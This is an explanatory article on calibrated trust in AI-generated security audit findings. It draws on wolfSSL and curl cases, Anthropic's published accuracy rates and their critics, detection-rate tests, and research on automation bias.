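# Calibrated trust in AI-generated security audit findings that cannot be fully re-verified

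## What is an AI-generated security finding, and why can it often not be fully checked?

A security audit is a search of software for flaws that an attacker could use. Human auditors once did this work using static analysers, which scan source code for suspicious patterns, and fuzzers, which feed a running program malformed input until it crashes. Large language models now do much of the same work. A model reads the code, identifies possible flaws and, in the better set-ups, writes a small program to test for them. It then produces a list of findings, each a claim that a particular flaw exists at a particular place in the system. Somebody has to decide what to do about each finding, often before anyone has fully checked it.

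### One finding from code to advisory

wolfSSL is an open-source library that other programs use to encrypt their connections. In March 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a language model made by the company Anthropic, produced a finding about it, and the history of that finding is now public in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-VV0PRKKV · wolfssl/wolfssl*.

The flaw is in a function that copies one section of a digital certificate (the file a server uses to prove its identity) into a fixed-size block of memory. The code checked the length of only the section's first field, a key identifier, and then copied all the fields. An attacker could therefore write a certificate with a 20-byte key identifier, which would pass the check, and a 4,000-byte issuer name, which would overwrite memory past the end of the block. At the least, this can crash the program, and it may let the attacker take control of it.

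When the model first produced this claim, it was a candidate finding, meaning that nobody else had reviewed it. The next step was triage, which determines whether a finding is real and how urgent it is. Calif, an outside security firm, judged the flaw real and rated its severity medium, where Claude had rated it high. Calif also sent the report to wolfSSL's maintainers, who received and acknowledged it on 27 March. On 3 April they merged a fix that measures the length the code actually copies. They also added a test that builds an oversized certificate and confirms that the library rejects it. The patched version came out on 8 April. A public advisory followed a day later under the identifier CVE-2026-5447, which refers to the flaw's entry in CVE, the common catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Anthropic released its own analysis on 21 May.

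Few AI-generated findings get as far as a fix. On 2 November 2026, the public dashboard for Anthropic's programme listed 37,966 candidate findings from its models (Anthropic, 2026). Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, answered 3,635 and fixed 629. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of those reports straight to maintainers without outside review, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

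### Errors, severity and threat models

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break a security property, such as the secrecy of data. A flaw without that consequence is an ordinary bug. Whether a flaw is a vulnerability can depend on how the software is built and used. The faulty wolfSSL code exists only in builds with certain options switched on, and it runs only when an application reads an untrusted certificate and then re-encodes or re-signs it, as some traffic-inspecting proxies do. An ordinary encrypted connection never reaches it. Projects settle such cases with a threat model, a statement of which attackers and harms they defend against. Anthropic's dashboard uses the label "won't fix" for real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to repair, for instance because they fall outside the project's threat model.

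Severity is a rating of how much damage a vulnerability could do, usually on a scale of critical, high, medium and low. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) keeps separate ratings from the model, the outside firm and the maintainer because they may differ. The rating can also depend on the version of the scoring system. CVSS, the standard system, scores the wolfSSL flaw 6.3 out of 10 (medium) in version 4.0 and 7.5 (high) in version 3.1.

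An audit can go wrong in two directions. A false positive is a finding that reports a vulnerability where there is none. A miss is a real vulnerability within the audit's scope that the audit did not report. Each error has its own measure:

- Precision is the share of reported findings that are right.
- The detection rate is the share of existing vulnerabilities that the audit finds.

Suppose a program contains 20 vulnerabilities and an audit reports ten findings, nine of which are correct. The audit's precision is 90%, but its detection rate is only 45% because it missed eleven vulnerabilities. In practice, only the precision is available, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a real program contains.

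Anthropic publishes its precision as a "true positive rate", which is confusing because in statistics that term means the detection rate. It also counts duplicates and "won't fix" bugs as correct findings. This is defensible, but a reader who takes the figure as the share of findings worth fixing will overestimate that share.

### Three readers

Maintainers are best placed to check a finding, but they lack time. They know what the code is for, can read the suspect lines alongside their change history, and can run a reproducer (an input or program that triggers the flaw) if the report includes one.

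A security team that buys a scan, whether of its own product or of the open-source parts inside it, has less information. It can run a reproducer too, and it knows how its own systems are configured, which is sometimes enough. For the wolfSSL finding, the team could check whether its build enables the relevant options. If it doesn't, it hardly matters to the team whether the flaw is real. But the team did not write the library. The advisory also doesn't list the affected versions, so the team would have to work out whether its copy is older than the fix.

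The downstream user sees a summary, a count or a badge on a product page. They can confirm that an advisory exists and that their installed version is newer than the fix. They can't check the reasoning behind the finding, so whether they believe it depends on whether they trust whoever vouched for it.

### Why checking falls short

In August 2026 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published results that put all three readers in roughly the same position as the downstream user. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* (Zou, 2026) describes NOVA, a system that spent two months on 3,915 open-source projects and reported 14,090 vulnerabilities. NOVA works without human involvement until the final review. For each project, it reads the source code and the project's history, lists candidate vulnerabilities, writes a reproducer, replays it in a clean environment,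 drafts a patch and produces a report.

Zou calls the findings confirmed. Replaying a reproducer is a much better test than having a second model review the findings, but the system that made the claims also ran the tests, and nobody outside can repeat them. As Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* pointed out, Unit 42 named no affected project, published no CVE identifier and did not say when it had told the maintainers. It compared its findings with public records, and 85 of them matched. Zou presents the remaining 99.4% as previously unreported. That may well be true, but a flaw that does not exist would also have no match, so the lack of a match does not show that a finding is real. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against unpatched flaws, which the same article promotes.

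The findings are also unevenly spread across projects. In Zou's breakdown, 82 projects in four of the six language groups account for 7,973 of the findings, well over half. A few large applications produced many findings each, while thousands of small packages produced one or two, or none.

Volume alone would make full checking impractical in most cases. At one hour per finding, one person would need about seven working years to check NOVA's list. Anthropic's outside firms had reviewed about one candidate in six by November, and the company calls this human review the rate-limiting step. SRLabs, a security consultancy that uses AI in its own audits, likewise argues in *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* that models have made findings easy to produce, while experts still need as much time as before to establish context and impact.

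*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 security and non-security bug reports from 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. An AI system had discovered the problem in 396 of them, and maintainers had given no definite verdict on most of those (62.37%). This is partly because the reports were recent, since 372 of the 396 dated from 2026 and the researchers stopped collecting replies on 24 October. Recency doesn't fully explain it, however, because the AI-discovered reports also drew about one fewer maintainer action, such as a request for information or an attempt to reproduce the fault, than other reports from the same project and quarter. The percentages may be slightly off because a language model labelled the reports, with people resolving only the cases where a second model disagreed.

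Deliberate secrecy is a separate obstacle to checking. Attackers can exploit an unrepaired vulnerability, so finders tell the maintainer before the public. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* has given maintainers 90 days before details go public. For reports from January 2027, the default falls to 30 days for critical and high-severity findings and 45 days for the rest, or to the release of a patch if that comes sooner. Anthropic generally withholds full technical details for 30 days after a patch so that users have time to install it.

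During the wait, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a sealed record of the finding. Anyone can later recompute the hash to confirm that the record has not changed, but a match does not show that the finding is correct. The record may also contain little detail. For the certificate-copying flaw, Anthropic left the description, location and code version blank, so the hash covers little more than the project's name, the kind of flaw and its severity. For another wolfSSL finding, a critical flaw that allowed forged certificates, readers cannot check the hash at all. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* went public in June 2026 without the sealed record because the record mentions other findings that are still secret.

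Even with full access, many readers could not judge whether a finding is a real flaw. A crash is easy to recognise, but only 8% of NOVA's findings belong to the categories that fuzzers have long handled. The rest include many flaws such as broken access control, where the program runs normally but gives the wrong person access. Recognising such a flaw requires knowing who was supposed to have access. SRLabs notes that this knowledge is often missing for AI-written code because no person ever recorded what the code was for, so reviewers must reconstruct its purpose before they can assess whether it is safe. Liu and colleagues list expected behaviour, misuse of the software and out-of-scope matters among the reasons maintainers rejected reports. In all of these cases, the reporter may have described the code accurately but been wrong about what the software was supposed to guarantee its users.

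Sometimes few people have the expertise to check a finding. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl* describes a flaw in how wolfSSL encrypted messages with the ARIA cipher. The encryption method needs a new number, called a nonce, for every message, but wolfSSL was reusing them. According to the report, which has no reproducer, nobody had yet triggered the flaw in a running program. Calif still confirmed it, and the maintainers fixed it by making the nonce advance after every message. A cryptographer can follow the problem from the code, but most people responsible for a product that contains wolfSSL cannot. They would also find that Calif rated the flaw's severity high while the maintainer rated it medium.

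Rerunning a language model's audit is a limited check on its findings. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run with the same instructions can produce different findings, and the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model in the meantime. Small changes to the input can also affect the result. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which renaming variables, without changing the program's logic, changed a model's verdict on whether code was vulnerable. Much of the work it surveys used models that are now old, and current ones may be more consistent. Even with a better model, though, a second run that doesn't report the flaw wouldn't prove the flaw is absent, and one that does report it might be repeating the first run's mistake. A reproducer is more useful than a second audit because it lets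 the reader test the claim itself.

The hardest audit result to check is a clean report, because one working input is enough to prove that a vulnerability exists, but no single test can prove that none does. NOVA's developers ran several models over the same 14 projects. The most productive model found 235 flaws that their pipeline confirmed, 185 of which no other model found. The least productive found 139, including 93 that no other model found. An audit using only the most productive model would therefore have missed at least those 93 flaws, and the number that all the models missed is unknown.

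### Calibrated trust

If readers cannot check everything, they have to trust some findings more than others. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is for that kind of finding. Trust differs from reliance, which is what a person does with a finding, whatever they say about trusting it. SRLabs recounts a case from OpenSC, a smart card library, in which a developer proposed replacing a function partly because it kept triggering automated warnings. One observer thought the change was meant to quiet the warnings and did not reflect a belief that the old code was dangerous. If he was right, the project relied on the warnings even though it did not trust them.

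People can accept wrong findings (over-reliance) or reject correct ones (under-reliance). Automation bias, the habit of letting a machine's judgement replace one's own search for evidence, makes over-reliance more likely. A published precision figure only partly helps prevent these two errors.

In an invented example, an AI audit reports 100 findings, of which 90 are right. One reader knows this rate and gives every finding a 90% chance of being real. Her estimate is correct on average, but she can't tell which ten findings are wrong. If she has time to re-check ten, she must pick them at random and can expect to catch one error. A second reader notices that 60 of the findings come with a reproducer and 40 do not. Only one of the 60 is wrong, compared with nine of the 40. He believes in the same overall rate, but he spends his ten checks on the 40 and can expect to catch a little more than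 two errors. A third reader sorts the findings into the same two groups but distrusts AI systems, so he gives each finding in the first group a 60% chance of being real and each in the second 30%. He is right to trust the first group more, but both estimates are far too low. If he discards every finding he rates below 50%, he loses 31 real vulnerabilities.

A reader's overall trust can match the average accuracy of the findings even if the reader can't tell which ones are correct, and the reverse is also possible. A publisher can supply the average as a single number, but to tell correct findings from incorrect ones, the reader needs to see some feature that differs between them.

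Ding and colleagues observe that a clear, well-organised report once suggested a careful author, and that language models have weakened this signal by giving everyone's reports the same polish. Figures from Liu and colleagues fit this account. They graded 50.7% of reports with AI involvement as highly complete, against 33.8% of the others, yet maintainers who reached a verdict confirmed the two groups at about the same rate once the researchers compared similar reports. Completeness still helps predict whether maintainers will confirm a report. Across all the reports with a verdict, they confirmed 60% of the most complete and 38% of the least complete. A reader who judged reports by completeness alone would do better than chance but would still accept many wrong ones.

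## How often are the findings right, and why do published rates disagree?

In November 2026, two very different figures were circulating for the accuracy of Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic's dashboard, outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of reviewed findings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over networks, accepted only 11.1% of the vulnerabilities that the company's scanner reported to them. Both figures are accurate counts. They differ mostly, but not entirely, because the two groups of reviewers were answering different questions. Neither figure shows how many of the unreviewed findings are right.

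### curl in 2026

In January 2026 curl closed its bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, because poor AI-written reports had swamped it. By April most incoming reports were good. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes receiving many high-quality reports from researchers who use AI in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (May 2026). He also says AI scanning tools from other suppliers led to two to three hundred bug fixes and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities over the previous eight to ten months.

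Stenberg described a scan of curl, about 178,000 lines of code, with Anthropic's Mythos model. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, which the model had confirmed itself by checking each suspected flaw against the source code before recording it. curl's security team spent several hours on the five and accepted one, at low severity. Three were false positives because they described limitations that curl's documentation already mentions. The last was an ordinary bug.

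Five findings are too few to establish a rate. For one in five, the Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for a proportion from a small sample, runs from about 4% to 62%. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. On this evidence, the model was good at finding bugs but much less good at identifying which ones mattered for security.

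A larger test followed in November. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes a free service that periodically scans the code of open-source projects that volunteer and sends them the model's reports without human review. curl joined at the end of October, and on 5 November it received an email reporting 45 vulnerabilities, of which the scanner rated one medium and 44 low. Each finding came with a report and reproducer, and many had a suggested patch. The delivery also contained 23 findings that the scanner classed as ordinary bugs, which curl had not yet analysed when Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) appeared on 18 November.

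By then the maintainers had reached an initial verdict on all 45 claimed vulnerabilities:

- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. One of these was the finding that the scanner had rated medium.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs at all.
- One was the reverse of the truth. It urged curl to replace a correct piece of code with an inferior method, which would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about.

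Articles from earlier in November give less complete counts, because curl was still working through the reports.

Stenberg concludes that the reports are high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". In this batch, 80% of the reported vulnerabilities turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of those curl received earlier in the year. Curl also confirmed a smaller share than its 2026 average. He adds that many of the problems are theoretical and that no user ever ran into them. The reports are also too long, and most fixes still took human effort. Eleven of the bugs remained unfixed when he wrote, and he suggests that curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

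### What the 94.2% counts

Six outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's findings by 2 November. They tried to reproduce each problem, then confirmed 6,009 findings (94%) and rejected 367. The confirmed findings include duplicates and "won't fix" bugs, such as those in code that an attacker can't normally reach.

Anthropic's practical reason for this rule is that the firms' verdicts come first, and nobody learns whether the project plans a fix until a maintainer has assessed the report. Most confirmed findings don't have a maintainer's verdict yet. Maintainers had received only 1,862 externally reviewed reports, fewer than a third of the number confirmed. Anthropic acknowledges that a firm may have made mistakes in either direction, and it recommends treating the count of confirmed findings as only "one proxy for impact". It considers the number of patches more reliable, although patches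 take a long time to arrive.

A small trial shows how much counting duplicates as correct can raise the reported rate. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), penetration testers (specialists who attack systems with the owner's permission) assessed 97 findings of high or critical severity from an early version of OSS Scanner. Anthropic reported that 85 met its criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. The dashboard's rule counts the duplicates as correct, so the scanner was right 96 times out of 97, or 99%. For a maintainer who wants to hear only about new problems, the rate was 85 out of 97, or 88%.

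Published rates differ even more when the severity rating must also be right. In May Anthropic published results for 1,752 findings that its model had rated high or critical, nearly all of them reviewed by the outside firms. Of these, 90.6% were real, but reviewers agreed that the severity was high or critical in only 62.4%. Maintainers' ratings are lower still. Patrick Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) covers the published findings that both the model and the maintainer had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers usually give their rating in a security advisory, so this comparison mostly covers findings that they had already accepted as vulnerabilities.

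### From 94.2% to 11.1%

The table sets out the counts so far.

| Findings | Who judged | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviewed findings, to November | Outside firms | Any real bug, including duplicates and "won't fix" | 6,009 of 6,376 (94.2%) |
| Findings the model rated high or critical, to May | Almost all by outside firms | Any real bug | 1,587 of 1,752 (90.6%) |
| The same findings | The same reviewers | High or critical severity | 1,094 of 1,752 (62.4%) |
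| Early OSS Scanner test, high and critical only | Penetration testers | Any real bug, including duplicates | 96 of 97 (99.0%) |
| The same findings | The same testers | Met Anthropic's disclosure criteria | 85 of 97 (87.6%) |
| OSS Scanner on curl, November | curl's maintainers | Any real bug | 41 of 45 (91.1%) |
| The same findings | curl's maintainers | A vulnerability | 5 of 45 (11.1%) |

The definition has the largest visible effect. If curl's 45 findings count as right whenever they point to a real problem, which is roughly the dashboard's rule, the scanner scores 91.1%. The 95% Wilson interval for that result runs from about 79% to 96%, so it includes 94.2%. Judged this way, curl's experience gives no reason to doubt the firms' figure. If only vulnerabilities count, the same findings score 11.1%, with an interval of about 5% to 23%. The change of definition moves the rate by 80 percentage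 points without altering a single verdict. (The intervals allow only for chance. Forty-five findings from one project are not a random sample of what the scanner produces elsewhere.)

The reviewers confirmed 62.4% of the May findings as high or critical, and a bug that severe is almost by definition a vulnerability. Some of the rest will be less severe vulnerabilities. The share of vulnerabilities among the findings the firms reviewed is therefore much higher than about 11%. Even under the strict definition, it is at least 50 points higher than the share among the findings curl received, and that gap needs another explanation.

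One likely explanation is that the findings had different severity ratings to begin with. The May figures cover findings that the model rated high or critical, while curl received 44 that it rated low and one that it rated medium. A low-severity finding is close to the line between a vulnerability and an ordinary bug, so a slightly more lenient reviewer will classify it as a bug. A high-severity finding can be downgraded a level or two and still be a vulnerability. Something like this happened in curl, where the medium finding was downgraded one level but still counted as a vulnerability, while 40 of the 44 low ones did not.

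The judges differed too. Anthropic's firms can establish that code misbehaves, but curl's maintainers decide what the project promises its users. Stenberg explains that the project is gradually raising its requirements for low severity and now more often treats far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs. Some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier, though he doesn't estimate how many. Both groups also have an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic engaged the firms and the maintainers have to deal with whatever they accept.

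Finally, curl is unusually hard to break. It has had years of fuzzing, several paid audits and then several rounds of AI scanning, all of which removed the easier flaws. This lowers a scanner's precision even if the scanner is as good as ever. Suppose that a scanner examines a number of suspicious places in a program, and that a share *v* of them are vulnerabilities. It reports a share *d* of the vulnerabilities and, by mistake, a share *f* of the harmless places. Its precision is then

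*dv* / (*dv* + *f*(1 − *v*)).

Suppose a scanner checks 1,000 suspicious places, with *d* at 90% and *f* at 2%. If 50 of the places are vulnerabilities, the scanner will on average report 45 of them along with 19 false positives, so its precision is 70%. In a hardened program with only five vulnerabilities, it will on average report 4.5 of them along with about 20 false positives, and its precision drops to 18%. These numbers are invented, but in general, if *d* and *f* stay the same, a larger share of the reports will be wrong when fewer vulnerabilities remain.

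Hardening can't fully explain curl's case, however. By 17 November, Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for 2026, so there was still plenty to find. Other people who reported on curl also had a higher share of their reports confirmed over the year, though they may have benefited from the older, looser standard for low severity, and they had presumably chosen which findings to send.

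The evidence doesn't allow a more exact division, because curl's findings differ from the firms' sample in severity, in who judged them and in the state of the code, all at once. One of Anthropic's firms could review curl's 45 findings without seeing the maintainers' verdicts, which would show how much depends on the judge. Running the scanner on a less scrutinised project and having its maintainers grade the low-severity findings would show how much depends on curl.

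### The findings nobody outside has reviewed

The firms had reviewed 16.8% of Anthropic's candidate findings by November. The other 31,590 could in principle be all wrong or all right, so the reviews alone establish only that between 16% and 99% of the candidates are real. Both extremes are far-fetched, but narrowing the range requires assuming that the unreviewed findings resemble the reviewed ones. They may not, because Anthropic gives priority to findings of high and critical severity rather than choosing at random.

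The May figures show how strong that preference was. Techzine reported that the model had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 findings (27%) high or critical. Yet findings with those ratings made up about nine-tenths of the reviews, based on the total of 1,900 reviews given in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). The firms had confirmed 1,726 of the 1,900 findings they reviewed, or 90.8%.

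Subtracting the severe findings from these totals leaves about 148 reviews of less severe ones, of which about 139 (94%) confirmed that the bug was real. Less severe findings were apparently no more likely to be false than severe ones. The calculation is rough because Anthropic assessed a few of the severe findings itself and the two totals may not match exactly. It also covers only whether the bug was real. curl's results suggest that for low-severity findings the harder question is whether a real bug is a vulnerability.

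The rate has risen since May. Between then and November the firms reviewed another 4,476 findings and confirmed 4,283 of them, or 95.7%. Newer models may be more accurate, or the firms may have received an easier mix of findings; the totals don't show which.

Most of the reports that maintainers receive have not been through this review, and Anthropic labels them as possibly containing false positives. This was already true in the spring, when maintainers had received 467 validated reports and 1,129 unvalidated ones, according to Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026). The firms' 94.2% figure comes from other findings, so a maintainer should not assume that an unvalidated report has the same chance of being right, though it might be nearly as reliable.

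Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* quotes Anthropic's warning that OSS Scanner's reports may be "incorrect or invalid". A month before curl received its 45 reports, Help Net Security noted that Anthropic also acknowledges they can overstate severity or misunderstand a project's security assumptions. Projects can reduce these two problems by telling the scanner how to rate severity and which inputs to treat as hostile.

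Experience elsewhere has been better than curl's. Help Net Security quotes Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, another heavily scrutinised encryption library, who called the AI reports of 18 months earlier "appalling" but considered those from Anthropic, including raw model output, as good as reports from people and sometimes better. This is one engineer's impression, not a count, but it makes curl's experience look less typical. So do the similar confirmation rates that Liu and colleagues found for reports with and without AI involvement, though these may change as more verdicts arrive.

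Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* raises two doubts about generalising from successes. The first is that outsiders can't tell whether the published examples are representative without knowing how often the unfiltered output is wrong. The dashboard has since addressed this, but only for the reviewed portion of the output. The second is that language models do best on software that resembles their training material, such as popular open-source projects and web frameworks. Industrial control systems, medical devices and custom banking software fall outside that material. All the rates in the table come from open-source code, so a hospital or bank that scans its own systems has little reason to expect the same results.

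### VulnCheck's objections

Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data for prioritising vulnerability fixes, is the most persistent critic of Anthropic's figures. Since April he has tracked Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic began using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities. He relies mainly on the public ledger where Anthropic lists findings it has reported or plans to report. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, Garrity (2026) counts 7,349 entries, of which 217 are marked fixed, 419 withdrawn and 1,654 duplicates (his table has 1,670). He asks how Anthropic's "true positive rate" could have risen from 90.8% to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals outnumbered fixes.

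The two sets of numbers don't contradict each other. Duplicates count as correct in the rate, so finding more of them can't lower it. The rate also covers only what the firms reviewed, so withdrawing any of the many ledger entries that never went to them wouldn't change it. And a withdrawn entry isn't necessarily wrong, because Anthropic uses the term for findings that were retracted, that repeated a known issue, or that were replaced by a new entry when their details were edited.

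Garrity and Anthropic also disagree about what the duplicates mean. Garrity takes them as a sign of delay, since the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that someone else will find and fix the flaw first. But Anthropic defines a "duplicate" in its ledger as the same bug as another of its own findings, which points to poor sorting inside the company. Garrity does have separate evidence of delay, because in September he identified 18 published findings that had been patched before Anthropic reported them.

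Poor sorting still creates extra work for maintainers. On 8 October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers who had asked for everything, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). By 2 November that total had fallen to 3,225 because, Anthropic explains, it had stopped counting the many findings that duplicated its other findings, along with some withdrawn ones. A maintainer who receives the same bug twice has to spend time recognising the repetition, even when both reports are accurate. The 94.2% doesn't reflect this work because it is a share of reports, not of distinct new flaws.

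The number of fixes is also disputed. Garrity counts 217 in the ledger, while the dashboard shows 629 patched findings for the same date. He had noticed a similar mismatch in September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421, and wondered whether the ledger was "AI-assisted and under-reviewed". The gap remains unexplained. It affects his claim that only 15 more fixes arrived in two months, because the dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same period. Even the dashboard's figure may be too low. SecurityWeek quotes Anthropic as saying that it was probably undercounting patches, because some projects fix a flaw without publishing an advisory and the company then relies on Claude to find the change.

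Neither count of fixes measures accuracy, because a correct finding can wait months for a maintainer with time to fix it. Garrity attributes 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 that the CVE catalogue published in 2026, and knows of only two that attackers have used. These figures are a reasonable argument against the more dramatic claims that accompanied Glasswing's launch, but they are little evidence of how often the findings are right. Some of the flaws may have gone unused because maintainers fixed them.

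Garrity's strongest objection, which he raised in June, is that the ledger's severity ratings come without the CVSS metrics that would show how an assessor arrived at a score. CVSS builds its score from separate judgements, such as whether an attacker needs a password or can act over a network. With those judgements, a reader could see whether the model tends to assume too powerful an attacker or too vulnerable a configuration, and correct for it, which a rating of "high" alone doesn't allow.

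### How much the audits miss

All the rates so far describe findings that an audit reported. Measuring the detection rate requires code whose flaws are already known, so researchers usually work with old versions of software from before certain bugs were fixed. On CyberGym, an academic benchmark of this sort, the best models' scores rose from under 20% in early 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). But CyberGym's main task is easier than a real audit because it gives the model a description of the flaw and asks for an input that triggers it.

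Anthropic has also run a test that includes the harder version of the task, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes. It used 21 known logic bugs from four open-source projects. In a logic bug, a program breaks a rule it is supposed to follow, often without crashing. Such a rule is called an invariant, and programmers often leave it unstated. The model received the unpatched source code and had to produce an input that would make the patched and unpatched versions behave differently. It had to infer the invariant from the code in the "blind" condition, while the researchers supplied it in the "informed" condition.

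In an ordinary code review, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs blind and 20 informed. When asked to argue informally that the code was correct and look for places where the argument failed, it found eight blind and all 21 informed. Fuzzing and symbolic execution, which are more traditional techniques, did badly even with the model's help. Fuzzing found no bugs blind and one informed. Symbolic execution, which works out mathematically which inputs lead to which parts of a program, found none blind. When the model was told the invariants, it spotted 13 bugs while reading the code for symbolic execution, but the symbolic engine could confirm only two.

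The best blind result was a detection rate of 52%, with a Wilson interval of about 32% to 72%. For that result, a bug counted as found if any of three attempts succeeded. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per attempt, so the test measures whether it could find a bug at all, not how many wrong suggestions it made, and a high detection rate is compatible with low precision.

The difference between 11 and 20 suggests that the model's main difficulty was working out what the code was supposed to do. curl's three false positives from May, which were documented limitations reported as flaws, may have a similar cause. If so, better information about a project's intentions would reduce both misses and false positives.

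Newer models did better on the blind code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Part of that improvement may be memory. Help Net Security reports that when the researchers named the bugs without showing the code, Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed afterwards. Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised, and ten of the other 12. Its result on those nine is still clearly better than that of Opus 4.5, which found one, and Sonnet 4.5, which found none. But real audits look for flaws that nobody has written about, and for those 56% is probably a better guide than the overall 71%, though it is uncertain because it is based on only nine bugs.

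The same runs on old versions of these four projects found 316 other distinct bugs, 189 of which the projects had already fixed or knew about. Anthropic was reporting the remaining 127 to the maintainers. A language model had verified the 316 findings, so some may be wrong. If most are right, the 21 bugs the researchers had listed were a small part of what was there, and a detection rate based on those 21 doesn't measure how many of the others a single audit would have found.

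## How do people respond to automated judgements?

Whether an audit makes software safer depends on its precision and detection rate, but also on which findings readers accept and how closely they still examine the code it didn't flag. Psychologists were studying both questions long before language models existed, mostly with pilots and people who monitor machinery. Research on security analysts and programmers who use AI is newer and much more limited.

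### Misuse, disuse and calibration

*Humans and Automation* (1997), by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, supplied much of the field's vocabulary. It defines misuse as relying on automation that doesn't deserve it, and disuse as ignoring or switching off automation that would have helped. False alarms are a classic cause of disuse. An operator whose warning system keeps sounding for no reason eventually stops responding, even to real warnings.

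Disuse of automated tools by software developers predates AI audits. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain et al., 2026) cites research in which developers avoided static analysers because the warnings gave them too little context to act on. Some developers interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) expected the same trouble with AI reviewers, and feared that false positives would lower their trust and distract them from real problems. Their fear is not a measured effect, but Stenberg's remark that curl may reconsider taking part in OSS Scanner suggests that it is realistic.

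John Lee and Katrina See took up the question of how much trust is appropriate in *Trust in Automation* (2004). They separated calibration from two other properties that are easy to confuse with it:

- Resolution is how finely trust changes as the automation's capability changes.
- Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular part of the system, or to a particular occasion, instead of to the system as a whole.

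In the earlier example of 100 findings, the reader who gave every finding the same chance of being real was calibrated on average but had no resolution, and the reader who distrusted AI had some resolution but was poorly calibrated. A reader whose trust was specific would, for instance, trust a scanner's reports of memory errors more than its reports of broken access control, and would revise both opinions when the supplier changed the model.

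Bappy and colleagues found that professional software engineers trusted AI about as much with security-critical code as with routine template code. They interviewed 15 engineers and then watched 14 of them complete a coding task with Google's Gemini. Most rated their trust in AI between 4 and 7 out of 10, and several compared it to a junior colleague whose work needs checking. The researchers attribute the similar trust across both kinds of code partly to the tool, which did not indicate that one was riskier than the other.

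Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey offered a third account in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), arguing that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both come from how people allocate attention. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants, and it appears mainly when other tasks compete for the same person's time. They also concluded that both problems affect experts as well as beginners, and that practice or instructions alone don't cure either one. If they are right, a warning at the top of an audit report asking readers to be careful will do little.

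### Acting on a wrong finding, missing an unreported flaw

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice. A curl maintainer would have made one by merging the harmful change that one of the scanner's findings recommended. An error of omission is missing a problem because the automation did not report it. A maintainer makes one by not reviewing a file because the scanner reported nothing in it, when a review would have caught a flaw.

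In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions, and some without. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. The volunteers without it did better on the monitoring task. Those with it missed events it failed to announce, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when other, fully accurate instruments contradicted them.

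The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same two errors in aviation and monitoring tasks and cites evidence of automation bias among AI users, including doctors making diagnoses. It adds that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

Automated judgements are harder to check in an audit than in the cockpit. Skitka's volunteers had the correct reading in front of them, but the evidence against a wrong security finding may be an access rule that nobody wrote down.

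Researchers who study alarms make a similar distinction between compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which means carrying on as normal because the alarm is silent. Their sense of "reliance" is narrow, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name. In an audit, taking a reported finding seriously is compliance, and releasing a product because the report lists no findings is reliance on silence.

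False alarms and misses affect people's trust in a machine differently. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley had participants perform a tracking task while monitoring a second system with the help of an alarm. The alarm was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Misses seemed to reduce only participants' reliance on the alarm's silence. False alarms reduced both that reliance and participants' compliance when the alarm sounded, and they harmed overall performance more than misses did.

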